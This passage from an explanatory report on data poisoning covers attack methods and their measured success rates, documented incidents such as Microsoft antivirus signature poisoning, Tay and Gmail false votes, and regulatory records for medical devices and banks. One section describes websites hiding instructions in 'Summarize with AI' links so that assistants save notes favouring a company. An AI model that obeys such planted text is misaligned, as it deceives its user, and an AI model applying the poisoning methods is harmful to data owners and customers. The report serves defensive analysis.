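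In both Fu's and Michel's experiments, the attacker cannot influence the training. A poisoner could add mislabelled copies of a record to the update that might contain it and then compare model versions, which should give a clearer signal than either method alone. If the copies arrive in a later update, the result is harder to predict, because a model that trains only on new data never trains on the copies and the original together.

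### A hypothetical lender

The following case is invented, but its success rates come from Wen and colleagues' tests on personal data.

A lender wants a language model to summarize letters from customers who are behind on their payments. A fraud ring has bought a marketing list with the names, addresses and phone numbers of 2,000 people, including 100 of these customers. The ring wants to find those 100 and sell them fake debt relief. It takes a popular free model, makes it memorize the 2,000 entries and uploads it under a similar name.

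An engineer at the lender downloads the wrong copy. It performs normally in tests, so the lender fine-tunes it on its customer files and connects it to a website for loan brokers. The website returns a probability with each answer. The ring signs up as a broker, enters all 2,000 records and keeps those that the model predicts unusually well:

| What the lender did | Customers found | Other people flagged |
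|---|---|---|
| Clean model, all parameters | 5 | 19 |
| Tampered model, all parameters | 87 | 19 |
| Tampered model, LoRA | 33 | 19 |
| Tampered model, 4-bit QLoRA | 5 | 19 |

With the tampered model and full fine-tuning, about four in five of the people on the ring's final list are in arrears, compared with one in five if the model were clean. Every month the lender fine-tunes the model on new files, and the ring enters its list again. A record that the model suddenly predicts better probably belongs to someone who has just fallen behind on payments and may be easier to deceive.

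These rates are probably too high for a real lender. Its files would not contain ten identical copies of each entry, and the ring would have to guess how the lender writes names and addresses. The lender could also have stopped the attack easily at several points. It could have exposed the false copy by comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one published by the model's maker. Removing names and addresses before fine-tuning would have left the ring little to test. Returning only the five most likely words with their probabilities would have helped less, since Wen and colleagues' attack still identified 45% of the records under that restriction.

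If the lender discovers the leak, a rollback won't help, because every saved version was built from the tampered model and the ring already has its list. The lender has to start again from a clean model and tell its customers.

### Poison that reproduces protected works

Poisoning can cause a model's operator to publish someone else's intellectual property rather than lose its own. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) describes such an attack on diffusion models, which generate pictures from text. The attacker picks a copyrighted picture, separates it into recognizable elements, and places each element in a different new picture with a caption that describes it. None of the new pictures looks much like the original, so they pass a filter that searches the training data for copies. After the model is fine-tuned on them, a prompt that combines the descriptions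 makes it put the elements back together.

In the experiments, the attack worked when poisoned pictures made up 0.2% of the fine-tuning data. More capable models were easier to attack, presumably because they are better at combining elements. If an online shop regularly fine-tunes an image generator on sellers' product photos, an attacker could pose as a seller and upload poisoned pictures, but at a rate of 0.2% they would need 2,000 in a set of a million photos.

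The operator can compare generated pictures with a collection of protected works before showing them, but this catches only copies of works in the collection. A record of who supplied each training picture would also help in a dispute. A rights holder who had planted the elements and written the prompt would presumably have a weaker claim than one whose picture the model reproduced for an ordinary customer.

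### Poison that extracts trade secrets

Poisoning can also expose a company's own secrets. Tramèr and colleagues trained small language models on about three million word fragments from Wikipedia, after inserting a passage that ended in a random six-digit number. The attacker, who knew the passage but not the number, added 64 copies of the passage to the training data, each followed by zeros instead of the number. The model then gave the zeros a very high probability, which made the true number easier to distinguish from the other possibilities.

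The attacker then ranked all million possible numbers by the probability the model assigned to each. On average, poisoning alone cut the guesses needed by a factor of about 3.5. When the attacker could also choose the text before the secret, half of the numbers took fewer than 230 guesses, compared with 9,018 without poisoning. Unusual text, such as computer code, worked best.

A supplier might try the same attack on a retailer that trains a language model on its contracts, to learn rivals' discounts. If the retailer's standard contract contains the words "agreed discount:", the supplier knows part of what comes before each rival's figure and can submit documents with false figures after those words. But poisoning helped the attacker in the experiment only if they knew at least eight word fragments of the text directly before the secret, and a phrase shared by hundreds of contracts doesn't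 identify a particular rival. The attack also only ranks possible answers. Someone guessing a password can try 230 candidates, but the supplier can't check which discount is right.

Removing repeated passages before training would reduce the effect of the 64 copies. The surest protection is to keep such figures out of the training data and let the model look them up only for staff authorized to see them. Filtering the model's answers helps less if the attacker can still see its output probabilities.

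### Owners who poison their own data

Some owners poison their work so that others can't profit from copying it. Nightshade, a tool from researchers at the University of Chicago (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), does this for pictures. To protect a picture of a dog, the tool makes small changes to it until an image model's internal description of it resembles that of a different image, such as one of a cat. People still see a dog captioned "dog", but an image generator that trains on the picture learns to connect the word with cats.

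Shan and colleagues tested the method on models trained from scratch and on existing models that continued training. Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt what the generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a chosen word. Such a small number can matter because relatively few pictures illustrate any particular word, even though a generator may train on billions. The damage also spread to related words, and attacks on many words at once made the generator worse at producing pictures of any kind.

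The researchers present Nightshade as a last resort against companies that ignore requests not to collect an artist's work. In their view, the poison affects only companies that ignore such requests, and the expense of checking and cleaning their data makes a licence more attractive. Artists have few other ways to enforce these requests. It is difficult even to prove that a model was trained on a particular picture, and *What Really is a Member?* (2025) examines how poisoning can undermine the membership tests that might serve as evidence.

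The main objection is that artists can't choose who trains on the poisoned pictures. A university group or a small shop may use a public collection without knowing how it was assembled. Because the damage spreads to related words, it can also affect people who want pictures of something the artist never drew. People with worse motives can use the same technique, including those who run campaigns to publish poisoned web pages. Defenders of the tool can answer that whoever collects pictures without permission creates this risk, but the small shop that uses the collection can still be harmed.

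A more important practical objection may be that companies can remove much of the poison. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues reported in *LightShed* (2025) that their tool detected pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98% of the time and could remove much of the protection. A large company can afford such cleaning, so the poison may mainly harm small users who don't know they need to clean the pictures. It could also harm artists who publish more freely because they believe their pictures are safe. A company whose model keeps learning can also try returning to an earlier version of the model and then training it without the suspect pictures.

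*Making Theft Useless* (2026) proposes a similar defence for company databases. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the diseases it treats, and a language model can look up these links to answer questions. The owner adds plausible false links, each with an encrypted tag. Authorized software uses a secret key to find and remove the false links before the results reach the model. A thief who copies the graph without the key gets the false links too.

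In the tests, a system using a stolen graph answered only 5.3% of questions correctly, while authorized users got the same answers as before. Attempts to clean the graph left about 80% of the false links in place. Unlike Nightshade, this method corrupts what a model looks up, not its parameters, unless the thief also trains on the graph. It does not protect against an insider who takes the key along with the data.

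The owner knows which facts are false and can keep them from legitimate users, so the risk to bystanders is smaller than with public pictures. But a thief could sell an adulterated drug database to a clinic that believes it is genuine, and the false links meant for the thief would then affect patients. A fault in the owner's key system could do the same, because an adulterated database, unlike an encrypted one, keeps returning answers that look normal when the key fails.

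## Documented incidents in deployed systems

Very few public cases meet the conditions for confirming data poisoning. An investigator has to show that someone deliberately altered the data, that the system learned from it, and that this caused the wrong outputs. Victims usually don't know which records are false and can't train a clean model for comparison, as researchers can in an experiment. Much of what companies have disclosed concerns attempted attacks.

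### Harmless files that antivirus software learned to block

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software started treating three harmless programs as malware, including one that installed a Brother printer. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reported that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. The paper traced the error to hundreds of altered files that someone had fed into Microsoft's automated systems the day before.

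Antivirus software recognizes many malicious files by signatures, patterns found in known malware. New malware appears too quickly for people to write every signature by hand, so Microsoft's systems collected suspicious files, classified them and generated signatures automatically. This is continuous learning in a broad sense, because the product changed in response to new data, although it updated a list of patterns rather than a model's parameters.

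The attacker inserted a fragment of a malware signature into a part of a harmless file that stores data such as icons. They uploaded the altered file to VirusTotal, a Google service that shares information on suspicious files with security companies. Microsoft's system received the file, found the fragment and treated the file as disguised malware. It then generated a new signature from the harmless part of the file, so the signature also matched the original program on customers' computers.

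*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports about 300 of these files between 6 March and 12 April. The sender used Tor, a network that hides users' internet addresses. A second series, of about 2,000 junk files, began on 29 April and seemed to test another weakness. Some of Microsoft's signatures identified a file by a short code computed from its contents, and two different files can have the same code. One junk file had the same code as the harmless program VisualBoyAdvance, so a signature that blocked the junk file would also have blocked that program.

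Microsoft had an incentive to blame an attacker for its own mistake, but the presentation identifies several of the files by their digital fingerprints, so other companies could check them. Few other incidents have such a complete record of the altered data, the system's response and the harm.

Many antivirus companies also passed the files on and wrote signatures for them. Two of the files ended up in the August test collection of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. A product could then have scored worse for ignoring a file that contained no malware.

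Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, described a similar attack on its own products in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted. For several months before November 2012, it received altered copies of legitimate programs, including the software for the gaming platform Steam. Its systems stored several dozen of them as malicious. The false alarms started only when the genuine programs' makers released new versions, which Kaspersky's software compared with the stored copies and blocked. The harm came months after the poisoning, so undoing only the latest update would not have removed the cause.

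VirusTotal was also the route for a later case. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks files until the owner pays). Someone had used a program to turn one original file into many variants, whose code was 74% to 98% similar. Some variants would not run, but security systems classified them as that ransomware anyway. A detector trained on them might learn to recognize features of broken files that pose no danger. The entry does not identify a culprit, any harm, or any detector that learned this.

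### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, the news agency Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused the company of being behind some of the altered files (Menn, 2015, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*). They said the company had secretly tricked competitors' products into blocking harmless files for more than ten years, most intensively between 2009 and 2013, and that its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals that he thought were copying his software.

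Kaspersky Lab denied ever running such a campaign, and Eugene Kaspersky called the accusations complete nonsense. The two sources declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters also said it had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident, in the version of its story that iTnews published as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*.

Kaspersky had openly run an experiment of this kind, telling VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 other companies had flagged them too. Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, on Kaspersky's website, describes this as a dramatic demonstration of how false alarms spread from one company to the next. The experiment shows that Kaspersky knew how to exploit the weakness and resented its competitors' copying, but not that it later exploited the weakness in secret.

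Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, had run a similar test. Its head, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the firm had sent slightly modified but harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them immediately, and about half of all products did so a week later. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone, and argued that a company that analyses every file itself can't be fooled this way. Even if the victims were careless, someone may have taken advantage of it.

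The chief operating officer of Avast, whose staff had found a wide range of doctored network drivers, suspected skilled malware writers of having fun at the industry's expense. At a private meeting in 2013, some participants suggested that a malware author was trying to learn how to avoid detection. Batchelder told his staff at Microsoft not to look for the culprit because he thought it was more important to fix the industry-wide system, which was based on trust. The accusation against Kaspersky therefore remains disputed, but the accounts of several victims are good evidence that the attacks took place.

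These tests also show why agreement between data sources can be misleading. When 14 companies flag the same file, all of them may have copied one false label instead of judging the file independently. Banks that train on shared lists of fraudulent accounts could have the same problem if nobody recorded where each label came from.

### False votes in Gmail

When someone marks an email as "not spam", they give the spam filter a label. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on protection against abuse at Google, described how advanced groups of spammers tried to exploit this by regularly reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Google counted at least four large attempts to shift Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018.

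An attacker might need fewer accounts for this than the size of Gmail suggests, because many people delete spam without reporting it. Suppose a spam email reaches 100,000 people and 1% of them report it. If the filter counted all reports equally, an attacker with 1,000 accounts, about 1% of the recipients, could cancel out those 1,000 honest reports.

Gmail did not rely only on these votes, since it combined several classifiers with other signals, such as the sender's reputation. Bursztein's account is good evidence that attackers tried to poison a very large system that learned from its users, because it comes from the operator and mass approval of spam is hard to explain as an honest mistake. He did not report whether any of the four attempts changed what the filter let through, so his account does not show that they succeeded.

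### How much Tay learned

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. The messages embarrassed Microsoft, which apologized and blamed a coordinated attack.

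Some of Tay's worst messages required no learning, although it is often listed as a case of data poisoning. Tay had a "repeat after me" function that repeated users' sentences on command. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* describes how users of the online forum 4chan organized a campaign to flood Tay with abuse and exploited this function.

eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says the chatbot Tay first repeated users' remarks and later produced its own. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists Tay as a poisoning incident in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI. According to a copy of that entry on the website PromptRiskDB, repeated messages skewed Tay's dataset, its algorithms began to learn from them, and it then used abusive language towards innocent users without prompting.

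Even an unprompted insult wouldn't prove that Tay had learned from users, because Tay might have been responding to earlier messages in the same conversation or using language from its original training data. Microsoft could have tested the explanation by putting the same questions to the launch version and the version it switched off. But its public apology did not explain the vulnerability in detail, as Statt pointed out in *Microsoft apologizes for ‘offensive and hurtful tweets’ from its AI bot*. Microsoft did say that it had expected Tay to learn through contact with users, so learning is plausible. The attack and the harm are certain, but it is unclear how much poisoning contributed.

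### An intern accused of sabotage

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It denied reports that it had lost more than $10 million and said its commercial products were unaffected. In November it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing them of tampering with code.

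A lawsuit sets out one side's claims, so it is weaker evidence than a judgment. The alleged method is also not data poisoning, because it changed the training program rather than the training data. The case is still relevant to the access that many experiments assume an attacker has. For example, one of the backdoor attacks that Guo and colleagues tested works only if someone alters the code that trains the model, which an intern on a research team may be able to do. But this intern was accused of disrupting work, not of putting a backdoor in a finished product.

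### Fake reviews and rankings

The trade in fake reviews involves far more false data than any of these cases. Amazon said it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. Research that the UK government published the same year estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories were fake. The US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, banned buying and selling fake reviews under a rule that took effect in October 2024.

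Amazon's figure counts the suspected fake reviews its filters caught, including any honest ones they blocked by mistake, but not the fakes that got through. The British estimate covers reviews that shoppers could see, but researchers had to judge from outside the platforms which ones were fake. Neither figure covers fake clicks or measures how much rankings changed.

That effect is difficult to measure because reviews also influence people. If a seller buys 50 five-star reviews and the product then rises in the search results, the ranking model may have learned from the fake ratings, from genuine purchases by shoppers who believed the reviews, or from both. A shop could separate these effects by recalculating the ranking without the fake reviews while keeping the purchases, but outsiders don't have the data to do this. The best evidence that fake activity can change recommendations on large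 services is still the 2017 experiment by Yang and colleagues on YouTube, eBay and other sites.

Bursztein reports that in 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores, hoping to push it down the rankings. He does not say how far it fell.

The person who benefits from fake ratings may not have bought them. Bursztein's team saw many cases of attackers promoting other people's legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get Google to punish someone innocent. A shop that automatically penalizes products with fake five-star reviews would give sellers a reason to buy such reviews for their competitors' products.

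### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies have found a way to influence recommendations without changing a recommender's training data. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that websites were hiding instructions behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Over 60 days, its security researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in links sent by email. The companies worked in finance, health, legal services and other fields, and one sold security products.

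The method relies on links that open an AI assistant with a question already filled in. The links are presented as a way to summarize an article, but the filled-in text also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant follows the instruction, it saves a note in its memory, which keeps facts and preferences about the user between conversations. When the user asks for advice on a purchase weeks later, the software adds the note to the question, and the language model may favour the company.

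Write the assistant's answer as

y = f(x, m; θ)

where x is the user's question, m the saved notes and θ the model's parameters. Data poisoning changes θ. A planted note changes m and leaves θ as it was, so Microsoft's term "AI Recommendation Poisoning" is broader than the definition of data poisoning used for trained models. MITRE also keeps the two apart. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers instructions added to an assistant's memory or to an ongoing conversation, while MITRE's *Poison Training Data* covers changes to a dataset or its labels.

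For the user, the result can look much the same. An outsider supplies false data once, the system keeps it, and later answers on one topic change while everything else seems normal. Memory also lets an assistant adapt to one person from very little data, much as a few fingertip tests calibrate a glucose monitor. One false entry can therefore have a large effect on that person, but none on anyone else. The two attacks also differ from a third, in which an assistant looks up a false web page while answering:

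| Where the false text goes | What it changes | Whom it can mislead | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's parameters | Anyone who uses the model | Rollback or retraining |
| An assistant's memory | One user's saved notes | That user | Delete the note |
| A web page | Only the answers that draw on it | Anyone whose question leads to the page | Remove or block the page |

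A planted note could still lead to poisoning in the strict sense if the provider later trained its model on conversations in which the assistant recommended the company. The preference could then enter the model's parameters and affect its answers to other users.

Microsoft's figures count attempts but don't show how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the notes, or whether anyone bought something as a result. The effect differed between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of serious harm, such as a small firm losing its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. On the other hand, links in email are only part of the traffic, since most people would see these buttons on websites.

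Attribution is easier than in the antivirus cases because each prompt includes the name of the company it promotes. Microsoft concluded that real businesses were behind all the prompts, and traced the method to free software that its makers advertise as a way to gain visibility in AI assistants. A rival could plant a clumsy instruction in another company's name, but that is unlikely when the prompt comes from a button on the company's own website.

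### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a group of anonymous people from the AI industry began a campaign called Poison Fountain against the training of AI models. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) explains that the group asks website owners to link to pages of deliberately false or harmful information. The group hopes that AI companies' web crawlers will follow the links and collect the text, and that models trained on it will get worse. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reports that its informant works for a major US technology company involved in AI.

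Poison Fountain's organizers were inspired by experiments in which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. But those experiments offer limited support for the plan, because the backdoor depended on a rare trigger, whereas Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general. False statements on ordinary subjects would have to compete with a lot of correct text on the same subjects.

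The pages also have to get into the training data. Companies that train language models commonly remove duplicates and low-quality text, so a page that many websites copied without changes might count only once. A constant supply of new, plausible pages would be harder to filter out.

The campaign's effect on any deployed model is unproven. Its organizers could look for one by including an invented fact in the poisoned pages and asking new models about it with web search switched off. A correct answer would show that at least some of the pages had reached the model's training data, but not that the model had become less accurate on anything else. An AI company could measure any damage directly by training two small models, one with the pages and one without.

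### Banks and medical devices

PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data* reproduces MITRE's cases for this kind of attack. Two are real incidents, Tay and McAfee's VirusTotal case. The third is an exercise in which researchers found that they could buy expired web addresses and replace pictures or text in ten popular datasets. Neither this list nor the other incidents described above include a confirmed case at a bank or in a medical device.

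This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. When a bank discovers fraud that its detector missed, it corrects the labels, compensates the customer and records a loss. It has no particular reason to ask whether the thief also wanted to change the detector, and the loss looks the same either way. If a criminal tries to change the detector by making unusual purchases with their own card and paying for them, the bank may have no loss to investigate at first.

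Medical devices may have offered attackers fewer opportunities. Their models were typically locked, at least until 2019, so a false reading could affect a model only if the manufacturer later used it for training. A false calibration can change a device immediately, but an investigator could easily mistake it for a worn sensor or a typing error. To recognize an attack, the investigator would need a record of who entered the value and the patient's true level at the time.

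### Why nobody can count the attacks

Known incidents probably understate the number of attempts, because poisoned data can look exactly like concept drift. Antivirus companies face a similar problem. Their products raise false alarms for many reasons, and the companies catch many of these alarms after only a few customers notice. When Batchelder and Jia searched three months of data for further attacks on Microsoft, they found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

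Companies also have reasons not to report attacks, since a public report can damage their reputation and show other attackers which methods work. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, the former technology chief of the antivirus company AVG, told Reuters in 2015 that AVG had received waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years, the last of them in early 2013. The known cases come mostly from security and technology firms, which have the staff to investigate and a professional interest in publishing, so the reports are weak evidence of how often these firms are attacked compared with others.

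People also label many other problems as poisoning. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters who are good at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Given the short delay, the chatbots more likely found the page by searching the web than by training on it, so it probably didn't change their parameters.

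Incident databases also contain errors. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) attributes the planted instructions to more than 50 companies, but Microsoft had found 50 prompts from 31 companies. The same incident can also appear in more than one database. MITRE's catalogue dates McAfee's VirusTotal case to 2020, while AVID published its entry in 2023, so anyone who added up the two databases by year would count it twice.

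## What surveys and regulators' records show about exposure

Nobody can count poisoning attacks reliably, so it helps to ask how many systems are vulnerable to them. That depends on how many models train on new data after release, and on who checks the data and the updated models. Regulators publish fairly detailed records for medical devices, partial records for finance and much less for retail.

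### What a change control plan allows

A US device maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker get such changes approved in advance. According to *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of an FDA webinar for manufacturers, a plan has three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will manage the data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

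Before releasing an update, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change, whether it followed the plan's methods, and whether the new version meets the plan's performance limits. If the update passes all three checks, the maker records the change in its own quality files and releases the update without another FDA review. If it fails any of them, the maker usually has to submit a new application.

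One example from the webinar is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as the system still finds a set share of real cancers and doesn't raise too many false alarms. The maker can release a version that is 20% faster and otherwise equivalent. To change the dose of the imaging drug as well, the maker has to apply, because the plan doesn't cover doses.

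Performance limits protect better against an availability attack than against a backdoor. A plan requiring 80% accuracy on clean recordings would have let a maker release the backdoored ECG network described earlier. The maker could also use the data-management part of the protocol to check where new records came from, which might expose the poison before training.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to Fibresolve, locked software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. After retraining, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears). The protocol also required comparing the two versions within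 subgroups of patients, and excluded patients' data from the test set if the model had trained on it.

Fixed targets help against slow poisoning. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points without failing a test. Using different patients for training and testing helps less if one supplier provides poisoned records for both. The subgroup comparison could reveal an attack on a group it tests, but an attacker might choose a group that the protocol doesn't list.

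### How many devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum. They found that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had a PCCP, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Those 43 are about 3% of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by mid-2026, though the current share may be higher because the count of devices with PCCPs stops at the end of 2025.

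Of the 43 plans, 90% reported a list of changes, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Notification helps detect poisoning, because a hospital can connect a run of odd results with an update only if it knows when the update happened. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% a notice in the device's interface, 30% direct correspondence and 18% release notes, with some using more than one method. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss an update announced only there.

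These figures measure how complete the plans are, not how many allow each type of change. The FDA recommends three types of change for AI devices. A maker may improve performance by retraining the model on new data from the same kind of patients. It may let the model accept new inputs, such as the same signal from a different source. It may also extend the device's use to a particular group of patients after retraining on more data about them. A plan limited to new inputs might involve no retraining, but the other two types of change both train the model on new records.

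The 5.4% shows that few makers have permission to release significant changes without another FDA review. It is not an estimate of how many devices an attacker could poison, because a maker without a PCCP can still retrain its model and submit a new application, and it can make minor changes without applying again. A glucose monitor that adjusts its calibration presumably needs no PCCP either, because the adjustment is part of the product the FDA authorised.

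### Whether any device updates itself

The FDA's rules can allow a device to update itself without its maker checking each new version. At the webinar, an official confirmed that the guidance covers continuously learning AI, where the software changes the model automatically. A maker's plan should state whether updates are manual or automatic, and whether they apply to all devices or only locally. The officials said that automatic updates add complexity, suggested limiting what they can change, and encouraged makers to discuss their plans with the FDA before applying.

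A hospital's local update could be easier to poison than a general one because it draws on fewer records, but the damage would stay at that hospital.

None of this establishes that the FDA has authorised a self-updating device. The webinar's examples are hypothetical, and the August 2025 version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, describes its purpose only as supporting "iterative improvement". The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices then on the market were locked, but this evidence is second-hand, and the FDA has authorised many more devices since. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a PCCP does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, but this doesn't rule out a narrow permission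 for one device.

Researchers could narrow down which of the 43 devices update automatically by reading their public summaries, where the FDA advises makers to describe the planned changes, tests and performance requirements. The FDA could settle the question by adding a column for automatic updates to its list of AI devices.

### Banks and other financial firms

In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, published their fourth survey of AI use, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Part of the increase may reflect changes in the mix of firms and the scope of the questions. Most of the detailed results come from 105 firms that completed the full survey.

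Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Autonomy is a poor guide to poisoning exposure. A locked model can block payments without human approval, while a fraud detector that only advises investigators may retrain every night on their decisions.

The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), comes closer to measuring continuous learning. In it, 118 firms reported that "automation with dynamic models" accounted for 2% of their AI applications. This figure probably understates continuous learning in the broad sense, because the category was part of a question about automated decisions. A firm might have classified a fraud detector that it retrains every week under another heading, such as semi-autonomous decisions.

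In the same survey, gradient boosting models, the family that includes XGBoost, made up 32% of AI applications, more than any other type. Firms commonly retrain such models on a schedule, so staff may be able to test each version before release. A third of the surveyed firms used AI to detect fraud, and another 31% expected to start within three years.

Banks have less control over models they buy. In 2026, third-party systems made up 39% of reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material, meaning important to their business or customers. For highly material third-party systems, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party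 systems.

A bank may therefore not know how often a supplier retrains a fraud detector or whose data it uses. If the supplier trains one model on data from several banks, false records from one bank can affect the others, much as one false label spread among antivirus companies. In the 2024 survey, the three most frequently named data providers accounted for a third of all those named, so one poisoned dataset could reach many firms.

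Lewis Silkin reports that the firms commonly used human approval and checks before release, but that continuous monitoring and periodic review were less common. This is reasonable for a locked model. If a model learns continuously, however, the check before deployment covers only the first version, and an attacker can send poisoned data after that check. A bank could close much of this gap by treating each retrained version as a new deployment, though that would be expensive for a model that changes every day.

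In 2024, 88% of firms using AI tracked measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. This monitoring can miss poisoning, because a bank usually calculates these measures from its own labels, which list any unnoticed fraud as legitimate.

These surveys overrepresent firms that use AI heavily. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a separate official survey from early 2025, in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Larger firms had adopted it at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. In the 2026 survey, ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones, so percentages of systems largely reflect a few big institutions.

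### What is missing for retail

Official statistics on retail mostly measure whether firms use AI, not how their models learn. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a UK government study of firms in general, covers which AI technologies firms use, in which business areas, how often and how much they spend on them. Daily use of AI doesn't show whether a shop's recommender trains on yesterday's clicks or on last year's dataset.

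A useful survey would ask how often a shop retrains each ranking, pricing or recommendation model, and what share of the training data comes from people without a verified purchase. It would also ask how much data the shop removes as fake, and whether it keeps old model versions so it can roll back. Large platforms could answer these questions from their own logs. They might reasonably object that exact answers would help attackers time their fake clicks, but a regulator could publish totals for the whole sector instead.

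Small shops are also hard to survey, because many use the recommender that comes with their e-commerce software and the owner may not know that it learns. It would be better to survey the few companies that supply this software than the thousands of shops that use it.

### What practitioners say about poisoning

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues asked staff at 28 organisations in interviews which attack would affect their organisation the most. The most common answer was data poisoning. One financial technology firm, which used machine learning to recommend financial products, worried about an attack like the one on Tay. Interviewees at 25 of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

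The question was about potential harm, so the answers don't show how likely an attack is or whether anyone had experienced one. The interviews also took place when Tay was one of the few well-known cases, which may have made poisoning easier to imagine than other attacks.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 139 practitioners about their concerns and their experience of threats. Respondents worried about unreliable decisions, leaks of business information and bias in their models. The researchers found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted whether it had faced threats. Organisations that had faced them, or expected to become a target, used more defences, but a company with few defences may not have noticed an attack.

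In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about how they used AI and compared the answers with researchers' assumptions about the six most studied types of attack. All six could occur in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that outsiders rarely have. This is a reason to give less weight to white-box experiments when judging what a customer or seller could do.

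Some companies that sell security products have tried to measure attacks directly through surveys. IO, a British company that sells compliance software, reported in 2025 that 26% of about 3,000 security managers in the UK and the US said their organisation had suffered AI data poisoning in the past year. If every answer were correct, the sample alone would contain nearly 800 victims, but the public record contains only a handful of cases, some of them doubtful.

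Companies hide attacks, so the two figures could differ widely and both be correct. But few security managers are likely to have the evidence to confirm poisoning. Some may have counted a prompt injection, a faulty data feed or an attempt that a filter blocked as poisoning. Others may have answered no because they didn't know they had been attacked. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower.

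A more reliable survey would avoid the term "data poisoning" at first. It could ask companies whether they had removed training records in the past year because they suspected tampering, what evidence they had, and whether they had retrained the model without those records and compared the results. Only companies that had made this comparison could say how much damage the records had done.

### Legal duties in December 2026

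In the United States, the legal basis for PCCPs is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 524B of the same act requires makers of software devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. A new quality-system regulation, in force since 2 February 2026, adopts the international standard ISO 13485 with some additions. These rules are binding, but they cover devices and cybersecurity in general and do not specifically address poisoned training data.

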